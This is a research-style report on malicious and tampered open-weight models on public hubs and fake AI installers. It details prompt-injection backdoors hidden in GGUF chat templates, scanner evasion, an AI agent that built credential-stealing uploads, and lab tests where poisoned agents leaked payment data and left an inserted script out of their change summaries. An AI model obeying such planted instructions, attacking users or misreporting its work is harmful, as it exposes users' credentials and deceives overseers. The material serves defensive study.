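In December 2026, Baskin's *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* described a campaign on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. The repositories appeared to offer ordinary software but delivered a program that steals passwords and developers' data. Three months earlier, Microsoft had warned about a malware installer that posed as a legitimate download service and imitated brands including Razer, Kaspersky and Microsoft's own Edge browser, according to TechRadar's *A malware installer posing as a legitimate download service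 is infecting brands* (2026).

Other attackers hid malicious code in a genuine program. Rogue Authority's *One bad file in a good app* (2026), which the AI model Claude wrote while working as an agent, examines three fake installers for the open-source 3D-printing program PrusaSlicer and the design program Affinity. They instead installed a complete copy of GitHub Desktop, an open-source program, with one script changed. The script contacted the attackers every three minutes and ran whatever they sent, which in tests included two programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

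Signatures were little help against this. GitHub's signature on the main program was still valid because the attackers had changed only a file next to it. One of the fake installers also had a valid signature, in the name "BG Sound". A user would have had to notice that this name had nothing to do with PrusaSlicer or Affinity.

A checksum did work in another case. In November 2026, AhnLab's *Software Supply Chain Attack via the Official SoftwareOK Website* (2026) revealed that the official site for Q-Dir and DesktopOK, two free Windows utilities, had been delivering altered installers. IntelFusions' *Hackers poisoned Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads with a RAT* (2026) explains that each installer ran the genuine, signed program while quietly downloading a remote-access trojan. The altered files did not match the SHA-256 checksums on the download page, which the attackers had apparently not changed.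 Some users received the malware through automatic updates, so they had no occasion to compare checksums.

Hahn (2026), in *OpenSUpdater Hides in Recompiled 7zip SFX, Evading Analysts*, found a case in which attackers changed the open-source code itself. They recompiled the part of 7-Zip that makes an archive unpack itself and hid a malware loader inside. Analysts easily miss the loader because nearly all the code around it is harmless and familiar.

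### Six predictions for models

If copies of open-weight models follow the pattern of download sites, the following should hold.

1. Most people who redistribute models are honest, and a few accounts cause much of the harm. Two of Rivera and colleagues' 20 portals supplied nearly half of the flagged files, and bad uploaders often appeared on several portals. This is the best-supported prediction, although it rests on proprietary programs.

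2. Tampering usually leaves the original product working and adds something around it. Pay-per-install networks did this, as did the attackers in the SoftwareOK and GitHub Desktop cases. For models, this would mean an added script, a changed chat template or an extra program more often than altered weights. The support is fairly good, but the 7-Zip case is an exception. It is also less clear what to expect from conversions, since their weights differ from the official ones anyway.

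3. Tampering appears where the maker leaves a gap, such as a model with no official small version. The support for this is weak. SourceForge did wrap GIMP after its developers had moved their downloads elsewhere, but none of the measurements tested the idea. The attackers in the SoftwareOK case used the maker's own site.

4. The payload depends on what pays. Toolbars were common when an American installation earned $1.50, and the 2026 campaigns went after passwords and cryptocurrency. People who run models locally are often developers, so their passwords and access keys would be an obvious target. The link between payment and bundling is strong for 2015, but nobody has measured what caused the later change.

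5. The scanners that hosts rely on miss new cases. VirusTotal had never seen Vittalia's files when Rivera and colleagues downloaded them, and pay-per-install networks changed their file formats whenever Google's scans improved. The support is good for new files. Scanners did better later, and flagged all of Vittalia's files once someone had submitted them.

6. Popularity is no sign of safety. Uptodown had the most visitors of Rivera and colleagues' 20 portals and the fourth-highest share of flagged files. Trend Micro's *A closer look at unpopular software downloads* (2018) found that malicious downloads came from very popular sites more often than harmless ones did. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that popular files are more dangerous than obscure ones. Emsisoft's top 50 points that way, but it has no matching sample of obscure programs, and VLC, Firefox and 7-Zip were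 clean.

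## Fake and altered models found on public sites

SourceForge and Download.com gave people the program they wanted, bundled with extra software. In the best-documented malicious uploads of 2026, people mostly got no working model. The repositories used the name or description of a well-known model, but the files contained malware.

These uploads are therefore impersonation rather than repackaging, in which the original product still works. Users have some reason to be suspicious when a new model won't load, but none when it answers normally, so known cases may understate how common repackaging is.

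### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, identified malicious code in the repository on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how the code worked.

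The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model) almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's own PDF. The copy differed in one place, where it told people to download the repository and start a script. On a Windows computer, this is what followed:

1. The script ran a dummy model on made-up data and printed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loader.
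2. It called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which verified nothing. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.
3. The command downloaded a second script, which sought administrator rights, exempted the malware from Microsoft's antivirus and started it.
4. The malware collected saved passwords, login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers. It also took settings from FileZilla, which can include passwords for servers.

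On Linux and macOS the hidden command failed without showing an error.

The attackers could replace the command on the text-sharing site at any time, much as CNET's server could switch toolbars. A scan or checksum of the repository would have checked the loader script but not the password-stealing program.

The function's name could have reassured anyone who skimmed the script before running it. Comparing the page with OpenAI's would have been a better check, because only the fake page included an instruction to run a script.

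HiddenLayer doesn't say whether the repository also held OpenAI's weights, but people who followed the instructions apparently got only the dummy model. HiddenLayer also gives no scan results for the repository, but the hub's scanners didn't keep the fake from reaching first place.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and some digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits. These patterns are strong evidence that someone faked the likes, but only indirect evidence about the downloads, although the rate of nearly four downloads per second also looks suspicious.

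Some of the same accounts also followed an uploader called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories under that account, all from 24 April, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. One used the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other five had "GGUF" in their names and looked like volunteer-made conversions, including versions of Qwen3.6 and an "uncensored" Gemma 4. HiddenLayer doesn't report how many people downloaded them or whether any contained a working model.

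HiddenLayer also sees a possible link between the password stealer and attacks on ordinary software, which would mean that the same group attacks both software packages and models. In April, the server that delivered the password stealer had hosted another malicious program, which contacted a server known from a fake package on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code.

### Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

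In autumn 2026 the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, spread over seven accounts. The uploader presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, an older model family from Alibaba. The intended victims were people with graphics processors who run model servers using the programs Xinference or GPUStack. Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, gives a detailed account in Russian.

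The attack used remote code, meaning Python files in the model's repository. If the server's owner had allowed these files to run, the malware started before any model loaded, without needing a flaw in the server's software. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls such untrusted code a critical security concern for model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

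The most downloaded fake, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the computer's processors to earn coins for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and removed other miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

Leaving out the model is odd in this case. A password stealer can finish within minutes, but a miner earns more the longer it runs, and an owner whose model doesn't load may investigate. Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. The miner might have run longer if it had come with a working copy of Qwen2.

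The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The repositories had a little over 32,000 downloads in total, so that is roughly 16 cents per download, far below the $1.50 that an American toolbar installation earned in 2015. But if only a small share of the downloads led to mining, the attacker could have earned more per infected server than a toolbar installation brought in.

Pluto Security discovered the campaign's first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts connected with it, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which servers often run such programs, and take over the whole machine. When Pluto Security published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still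 available under another account.

Pluto Security has not identified the attacker, but thinks they speak Chinese and wanted money, based on comments in the code, the use of Alibaba's cloud servers and the hours of activity.

### An AI agent as the uploader

JFrog, another security company, discovered fake models that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of Meta's one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. The repository contained a program for stealing credentials and no usable weights.

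The agent had set up three ways to start that program. The configuration pointed to Python files that would run if the user allowed remote code. Two pickle files that appeared to hold the weights contained the same program. The chat template was written to escape its sandbox.

Up-to-date software blocks two of these routes. PyTorch has refused such pickles by default since version 2.6, and the Transformers library runs templates in a sandbox that stops the template attack. But some model servers run templates without a sandbox, and no update can protect a user who has chosen to allow remote code.

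Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran in a test on the uploader's own machine. It sent the data it stole to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so the test published the uploader's secrets, including a key for an AI service, a database password and a task list. JFrog concluded from these secrets, with high confidence, that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent was also operating a phishing server. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

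The account then changed its name and, five hours after the first fake, published a supposed Mistral model. This repository had no weight files, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The program inside searched for model folders and database settings that seem to belong to one platform for serving models, so the agent may have had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim.

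The damage was therefore small, perhaps zero. But the Qwen2 uploader returned within a few days of removal, and removals could be even less effective against an agent that can produce a new version in five hours.

### What the scanners missed

Hugging Face displays results from several security scanners, including Protect AI's and JFrog's. Both missed the Qwen2 miner. According to Antipov, they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognize harmful behavior in ordinary Python code. Such behavior is hard to identify automatically because legitimate Python code also downloads files and starts other programs.

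Attackers can also wrap a dangerous file in a format that the scanners don't read. In March 2026 a repository called lqc_model appeared on Hugging Face with a configuration for a Qwen2 model. Its only "weights" were a pickle that gave the attacker control of the computer that loaded it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that every scanner on the site showed either "No issue" or "Queued". The uploader had packed the pickle in TAR, an archive format that old versions of PyTorch used. PyTorch could still open it, but scanners built for the newer ZIP format either failed to read the file or skipped it. Academic researchers had already described this trick, and according to the write-up, lqc_model is its first known use in a real attack.

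A much simpler check, file size, would have exposed lqc_model. Its weight file was 10.2 KB, about 30,000 times smaller than the write-up's estimate for a real model of that design. Ofnuts also noticed the altered GIMP download by its size. File size is a good test for an empty fake, but it would not reveal a genuine model with a small script added.

Security companies had been finding malicious pickle files for some time. In 2025, ReversingLabs found models that opened a remote connection to the attackers, as heise online reported in *Hugging Face*. Rapid7 found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote-access trojans.

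*Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, by Peles, describes another case, a fake model that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. The file format was a clue, because the official DeepSeek models used safetensors and this one came as a PyTorch file. People were waiting for a successor to DeepSeek-R1, so many would have been eager to try a model with this name. The post is dated July 2024, which must be wrong because DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

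The researchers benefited from luck and attackers' carelessness in several of these cases. The Qwen2 attacker left backup files in an open account, the AI agent published its own passwords, and anthfu's loaders used the same address as the fake Privacy Filter. A more careful attacker might still be undetected. The companies that found these models also sell protection against them, so they have a reason to publicize each discovery, but the technical details they published are specific enough for others to check.

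### Installers for Ollama and LM Studio

The closest match to SourceForge's GIMP installer is a fake installer for running DeepSeek-R1 at home, which was distributed outside the model hubs. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, described it in 2025. An advertisement at the top of Google's results for "deepseek r1" led to an imitation of DeepSeek's homepage, where a button led Windows users to a download called AI_Launcher.

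The launcher offered to install Ollama or LM Studio, a similar program. It downloaded and ran the installer for whichever one the user chose, and also started malware in the background. The launcher apparently included no DeepSeek weights, but the user could then download them with the installed program, and so would have had little reason to suspect anything was wrong.

Securelist named the malware BrowserVenom. It installed the attackers' security certificate on the computer and sent the user's browser traffic through the attackers' server, which let the attackers read even encrypted pages. The malware needed administrator rights and stopped without them. The launcher also tried to download another program, which was no longer online when the researchers looked for it.

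Kaspersky's *New malware posing as an AI assistant steals user data* lists infections in Brazil, Cuba, Mexico, India, Nepal, South Africa and Egypt. No hub scanner could have caught the launcher because it never passed through a hub. Google accepted the advertisement and later suspended the advertiser's account, according to Cluley's *Malware attack disguises itself as DeepSeek installer*. Cluley expected the criminals to simply open another account.

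The launcher used the same technique as CNET's Download.com wrapper. The Ollama or LM Studio installer would probably have passed an integrity check, as the Nmap installer inside CNET's wrapper did. The launcher was the attackers' own program, so no developer had published a checksum for it.

CNET and SourceForge were established hosts showing paid offers, whereas the people behind the DeepSeek launcher had to imitate a trusted site and pay for an advertisement, and they gave the user no choice about the malware. The case supports the prediction that attackers will bundle other software with a working product, but not the idea that model hubs will do so themselves. No hub in the cases here added anything to the files it hosted.

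Most other fake installers for AI software simply impersonate real products. Within two hours on 30 November 2026, nine new GitHub accounts posted supposed portable Windows versions of local AI tools and models, including Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and the image generator FLUX. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* reports that the repositories had hundreds of stars, GitHub's version of likes, but no real code. Their instructions sent people to another site, where they were told to paste a command into Windows or open a password-protected archive. Pay-per-install networks had also used this trick.

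The same approach works for AI products that nobody runs locally. Kaspersky's *Malware disguised as AI agents* describes search advertisements that led to a close copy of the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The copy's installation command installed malware instead of the agent. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads on GitHub to spread malware in signed files.

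Düzgün found two uploaders, Mir2k and timdedid, distributing altered GGUF models rather than empty fakes. Their uploads are the closest thing to repackaging on the hubs themselves.

### Downloads and victims

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people a fake harmed, though news reports tend to lead with them. The table shows download counts beside the evidence of actual infections.

| Case | Downloads shown | Evidence of infections |
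|---|---:|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | About 244,000 | HiddenLayer reports no number of victims |
| qwen2-tiny | 28,412 | Across the whole campaign, nine machines seen mining together and about $5,000 in the main wallet |
| lqc_model | 108 | None reported |
| The AI agent's fake models | Not reported | No stolen data from a real victim |
| Fake DeepSeek installer | Not reported | Infections in seven countries, number not given |

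One reason for the gap is that attackers can inflate download counts themselves. A simple program can request the same file thousands of times, and a high count moves a fake up the rankings, where people see it. The inflated count for the fake Privacy Filter may therefore have led to some real infections, even if most of the 244,000 downloads were automated.

Genuine downloads can also outnumber the people making them. A server may download the same model each time it starts, and a company's automated tests may do so many times a day. People use models like a tiny Qwen2 for such tests, which might explain why one repository received almost 90% of the Qwen2 campaign's downloads. Security researchers and scanners also download suspicious files.

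Downloading these files was not enough to cause harm. The fake Privacy Filter harmed only Windows users who ran its script. The Qwen2 miner ran only if the user had allowed remote code, and BrowserVenom needed administrator rights.

Download counts can also understate the potential harm. A repository's counter does not include copies under other accounts or on other hubs, and the Qwen2 attacker used both Hugging Face and ModelScope. A single infected server may hold a whole company's passwords and access keys, so even the 108 downloads of lqc_model could have done serious harm if one of them reached such a server.

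## Scans of whole model collections

Researchers found the fakes described so far one at a time, often by luck, so nobody can tell from them how common tampering is. Scanning a whole collection gives a better idea. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes through the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. All five were GGUF models from two uploaders, Mir2k and timdedid.

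*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at 226,310. The scan also read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

### Mir2k and timdedid

Mir2k was a new account that created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and had the names of models people were waiting for, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably so that they would turn up in searches once the real models came out. The other two held working models that Mir2k advertised as uncensored. The attack went like this:

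1. Mir2k added an 11.47 MB Windows program to each model file, after the last tensor. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognizes.
2. Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates. Anyone who tried the models then would have seen nothing unusual.
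3. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, and about nine hours later replaced them again. The new templates added a hidden instruction, in French, to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.
4. If the user pasted that line into PowerShell, it found the largest GGUF file in the user's folders, copied the program out of the end and started it. The first version of the line had checked only one fixed location, which probably explains the second change.

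The program is a remote-access trojan called ollie. It steals passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It starts only if the user runs a command that the model prints, not when the model loads. Some people who run models at home run such commands every day.

People who downloaded the files before 26 November have the trojan without the trigger. A checksum of the earlier version would have revealed the new template, but the trojan would still have been on their disks.

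The other uploader, timdedid, targeted coding agents, AI programs that can run commands on the user's machine. On 21 and 22 November, timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at security workers. One was also falsely labelled "qwen3.8" in its name. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so nobody knows what it did.

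By 27 November, Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads and timdedid's three had a combined 482, for a total of 2,428. Faisal reports that the total had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. The headline of Düzgün's article refers to the downloads as "victims", but the article's text corrects this.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a sixth copy still available on Ollama's site on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 checksum matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, which let Cornelißen identify the copy as malicious without downloading it.

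In all five cases the model itself still worked, and the weights had nothing to do with the attack.

### Why 0.002% is a minimum

Five out of 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. Three of the five held copies of the same file, so the scan found only two attackers and three different files, too few to support a precise rate.

The scan also covers only what was online on one day. timdedid's first upload was on 21 November, so the same scan on 20 November would have found none of the five. It did not include fakes that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The share of repositories that are malicious on one day can be tiny even if attackers upload new ones every week.

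Düzgün's tool searches for harmful instructions in templates and for hidden bytes in GGUF files. It cannot detect altered weights, because a model trained to misbehave can have an ordinary template and a file of the right length. Detecting altered weights would require comparing them with the official ones or testing the model's behavior, which would be a large task because the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes.

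Attackers can also disguise a template to evade searches for suspicious patterns. Fogel and colleagues mention encoding the trigger phrase, or splitting the condition that checks for it across several blocks.

Some abuse of the hub involves no model. On 2 December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on pages that steer visitors toward password-stealing malware. A search of templates and GGUF files would miss these pages.

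### Who makes the copies

Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, or roughly ten files in each. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models there. If the two counts used similar methods, the number of GGUF repositories grew by about a quarter between April and Düzgün's scan in November.

The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, or one for every 575 files. A small team could read them all once, and then only the new ones. But many new templates are harmless changes, such as a company adding its own system prompt or a volunteer fixing a bug. A new template is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

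Nobody seems to have published how many people make these conversions or what share of downloads goes to the busiest volunteers, though well-known converters such as bartowski clearly supply many people. That share matters because an attacker could break into a trusted account instead of opening a new one. Siddiq and colleagues include a hijacked maintainer's account among their threat scenarios. Mir2k's more popular model got about 1,500 downloads in five days even though the account was unknown, and a tampered file from a well-known account would probably spread faster.

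Some copying between hubs is automatic. Siddiq and colleagues found that OpenCSG, a smaller hub, gained 3,863 repositories with custom code in August 2024. They attribute much of the increase to a new feature that copies repositories in bulk from other sites. Deleting a bad model from Hugging Face would not delete these copies, just as deleting timdedid's model there did not remove it from Ollama.

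Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which are labels for models with their refusals removed. Heretic is a tool that removes refusals automatically, so making such a model no longer takes much expertise. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed for breaking into systems, but its enforcement looks uneven. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had labelled for offensive cyberattacks, while similar models stayed up.

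All five malicious models belonged to the market for uncensored editions. Dividing five by the tag count of 6,500 gives about 0.08%, roughly 35 times the rate for GGUF repositories as a whole. This comparison is rough because the tag count is from July and includes other formats, and the five may not have carried the tags. But it fits the prediction that tampering appears in versions the original maker doesn't offer. The big developers publish no uncensored editions, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger, and there is no official checksum for the modified weights.

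Both campaigns would have been detectable anyway. The table in a GGUF file shows where the last tensor ends, so anyone can see extra data after it. Removing refusals from the weights does not require a new chat template, so a user could compare the template with the original developer's even though the weights differ.

### Code that runs when a model loads

A separate risk is malicious Python code in a repository, which the Qwen2 miner used. Siddiq and colleagues measured how many repositories contain code that can run when someone loads the model. They collected file lists from five platforms and searched them for the file names that the loading libraries treat as code.

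| Platform | Repositories | With custom loading code | Share | Automated malware scanning the platform documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | None |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | None |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | None, but maintainers review uploads |

That comes to about 46,000 repositories, which contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which files could run during loading and found 67,009.

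They then ran several analysis tools on those files. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its warnings were about `assert`, a harmless-looking Python statement that programmers use to check assumptions. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe ways of loading data. These are signs of careless programming that an attacker might be able to exploit, but they don't suggest that the uploaders meant any harm.

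Siddiq and colleagues searched for deliberate malware with YARA, a program that matches files against patterns from known attacks. It flagged 7% of the same Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches came from one rule for recognizing a 3D-graphics format, and many of the others came from rules about virtual machines. They found no clear evidence of hidden malware. This result is only partly reassuring, because pattern matching has the same weakness as the scanners that missed the Qwen2 miner, and the data were collected before that miner appeared.

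Users of the Transformers library can refuse custom code by leaving the setting `trust_remote_code` off, but for about six months this did not fully protect them. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-4372. An attacker could put a malicious value in one field of a model's configuration file, and the ordinary command for loading the model would run the attacker's code without warning.

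The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines that also had the kernels package. Pluto Security, the company that later exposed the Qwen2 miner, reported it to Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, and Pluto Security disclosed the flaw publicly in June. The company estimates that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times. Far fewer machines must have been exposed, because automated systems download the library repeatedly and many installations lacked the extra package. SiliconANGLE mentions no real attack that used the flaw.

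The flaw still makes the survey's 1.74% less reassuring, because during those months a repository with no Python files could have run code on an affected machine. Someone who followed all of Hugging Face's recommendations, by checking the file list and keeping the setting off, would still have been vulnerable. People who ran GGUF files in llama.cpp were unaffected because llama.cpp does not use Transformers.

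### What the hub's scanners search for

Hugging Face does more scanning than the other four platforms. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. Cisco announced that it would provide this scanning with an updated version of ClamAV. Hugging Face also checks pickle files for dangerous instructions and searches uploads for passwords and keys left in by accident.

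Two security companies supply further results. Protect AI's scanner catches exploits in pickle files and in files for Keras, another machine-learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog's scanner examines code inside model files and tries to determine whether it is malicious, because code in a weight file is often not malicious, according to Hugging Face. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that its product Xray may label a model malicious when Hugging Face doesn't, and vice versa.

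Large files may escape the antivirus check. Cornelißen reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits malware scans to files under 2 GB, which conflicts with the site's promise to scan every file. A user had asked about the same limit in a Hugging Face forum thread titled *ClamAV*. If the limit applies, ClamAV skips most conversions that people use, since even a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B is over 4 GB. It may never have scanned Mir2k's nine-billion-weight model.

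Besides size, another problem was that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the malicious files, as ThreatRoundup notes. Mir2k had hidden the trojan from simple searches, and a chat template is plain text that contains nothing a virus scanner would recognize.

Fogel and colleagues had already shown this by uploading several GGUF models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face. They published a screenshot of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, showing a completed scan and no warnings. They removed the models afterwards. In June 2025 they had described the attack to Hugging Face, which decided two days after receiving the details that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. Seventeen months later, Mir2k and timdedid used poisoned templates in real attacks.

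Fogel and colleagues proposed that hubs search for templates that insert a system instruction when the user's message contains a particular phrase. timdedid's template fits this description. The search might have missed Mir2k's template, which had no trigger phrase and added its instruction to every conversation. Comparing each template with the original developer's would have flagged both, but it would also have raised many false alarms about legitimate changes.

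### Models and download portals compared

At first glance, model hubs look thousands of times safer than the download portals of 2016.

| Count | What counted as bad | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Rivera and colleagues, 20 portals, 2016 | More than three antivirus engines flagged the file | 8% of files |
| Geniola and colleagues, eight portals and some developers' sites, 2016 | Six or more engines flagged a file | 1.3% of completed installations |
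| Protect AI, Hugging Face, up to April 2025 | The scanner reported something unsafe or suspicious | About 3.7% of repositories |
| Düzgün, Hugging Face, November 2026 | A malicious template, with or without a hidden program | 0.002% of GGUF repositories |

The third row comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), which reports 352,000 issues in 51,700 models after scanning 1.41 million repositories. The percentage assumes that each model had its own repository. It is more than 1,600 times Düzgün's rate for the same hub, mainly because Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious, and a pickle file can look suspicious without being an attack. Rivera and colleagues' looser rule had the same problem.

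The portal studies mostly counted PUPs such as toolbars, whereas Düzgün counted only attacks. About a quarter of the files that failed Rivera and colleagues' stricter rule were malware, which is roughly 2% of everything they downloaded. That figure is fairer to compare with 0.002%, but it is still about a thousand times higher.

The detection methods differ just as much. Rivera and colleagues could rely on antivirus companies with decades of experience with Windows programs, while Düzgün had one new tool that checks for a few tricks. Nobody has tried to count the model equivalent of a toolbar, such as a template that makes the model recommend a sponsor's product.

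Tampered GGUF files are probably rarer than bundled installers were. No one has found a pay-per-install business for models, and a GGUF file normally can't run a program when loaded. But the thousandfold gap reflects a narrow search as well as honest uploaders, and these studies can't show how much each contributes.

Düzgün's rate, like the portal rates, is not weighted by downloads, so it does not measure a user's chance of getting a bad file. Popular conversions could be safer than average because the busiest converters have reputations to protect, or riskier because their accounts are the most valuable to steal.

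### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

The chip company Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, its chief executive announced (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). More than 18 million people used the hub at the time. Huang promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. In late October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to finish in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

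SourceForge began bundling ten months after Dice bought the site and stopped after the next sale, so a new owner can greatly change a host's policy. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans anything similar. It makes its money from chips rather than download-page advertising, and it publishes more open models and data on Hugging Face than anyone else, so it would lose a lot if people stopped trusting the files there.

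## Laboratory tests of tampering in model files

Düzgün's scan found poisoned templates in two real campaigns, but it could not detect altered weights. Researchers have tested both kinds of tampering in controlled experiments. Most of these experiments create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In a template, the condition is usually a phrase in the user's message. Altered weights can instead be triggered by quantization, so that a model passes its tests at full precision but misbehaves in the smaller version that people run at home.

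### Wrong answers from an altered template

Fogel and colleagues changed only the chat templates in GGUF files of 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each altered template searched the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it found the phrase, it put an extra instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of any system prompt. Otherwise it produced the same prompt as the original template.

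The test compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase "please answer precisely", using 500 factual questions per condition. The altered template contained a hidden instruction telling the model to give plausible but incorrect answers. With the altered template and the phrase together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other conditions, it changed by less than two points on average. Some of that change probably came from the phrase, which alters the prompt even under the original template.

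The wrong answers were fluent, so a user would have to know the correct answer already to notice the error. For example, when the question was what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, the triggered answer was that he should become a doctor, while the correct answer was the priesthood.

Some models were much more vulnerable than others. Llama 3.1 70B got only 0.2% of the questions right, while Qwen3 4B still got 68%. Models that follow instructions well tended to be easier to attack, although the study doesn't establish that one causes the other. A causal link would make sense, because the hidden instruction sits where models are trained to follow instructions from the people running them.

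In another experiment, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, the models included a visible link in 90% of answers on average, a link inside an invisible HTML comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. Without it, no links appeared. The paper's summary figure of "exceeding 80%" fits only the visible and HTML-comment links.

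The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. All four ran the same template, so this is unsurprising. A program that ignores the file's template, as Ollama does for its own edition of Gemma 4, should be immune to the attack.

### When the model can act

A tampered model running as an agent can do harm without anyone believing a false answer, because it can act on a hidden instruction directly. Fogel and colleagues ran a poisoned Qwen3 14B in Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the text of the checkout form, so the user didn't have to type anything special. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and test card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three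 runs that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

They also poisoned a model for OpenHands, a platform for programming agents. When the developer asked the agent to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also inserted a script from the attacker's address and didn't mention the script in its summary of the changes.

In larger tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS 20B, 61% with Mistral 8B and 19% with Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B often reached its text limit while still reasoning, so its lower figure is not good evidence that it resists the attack.

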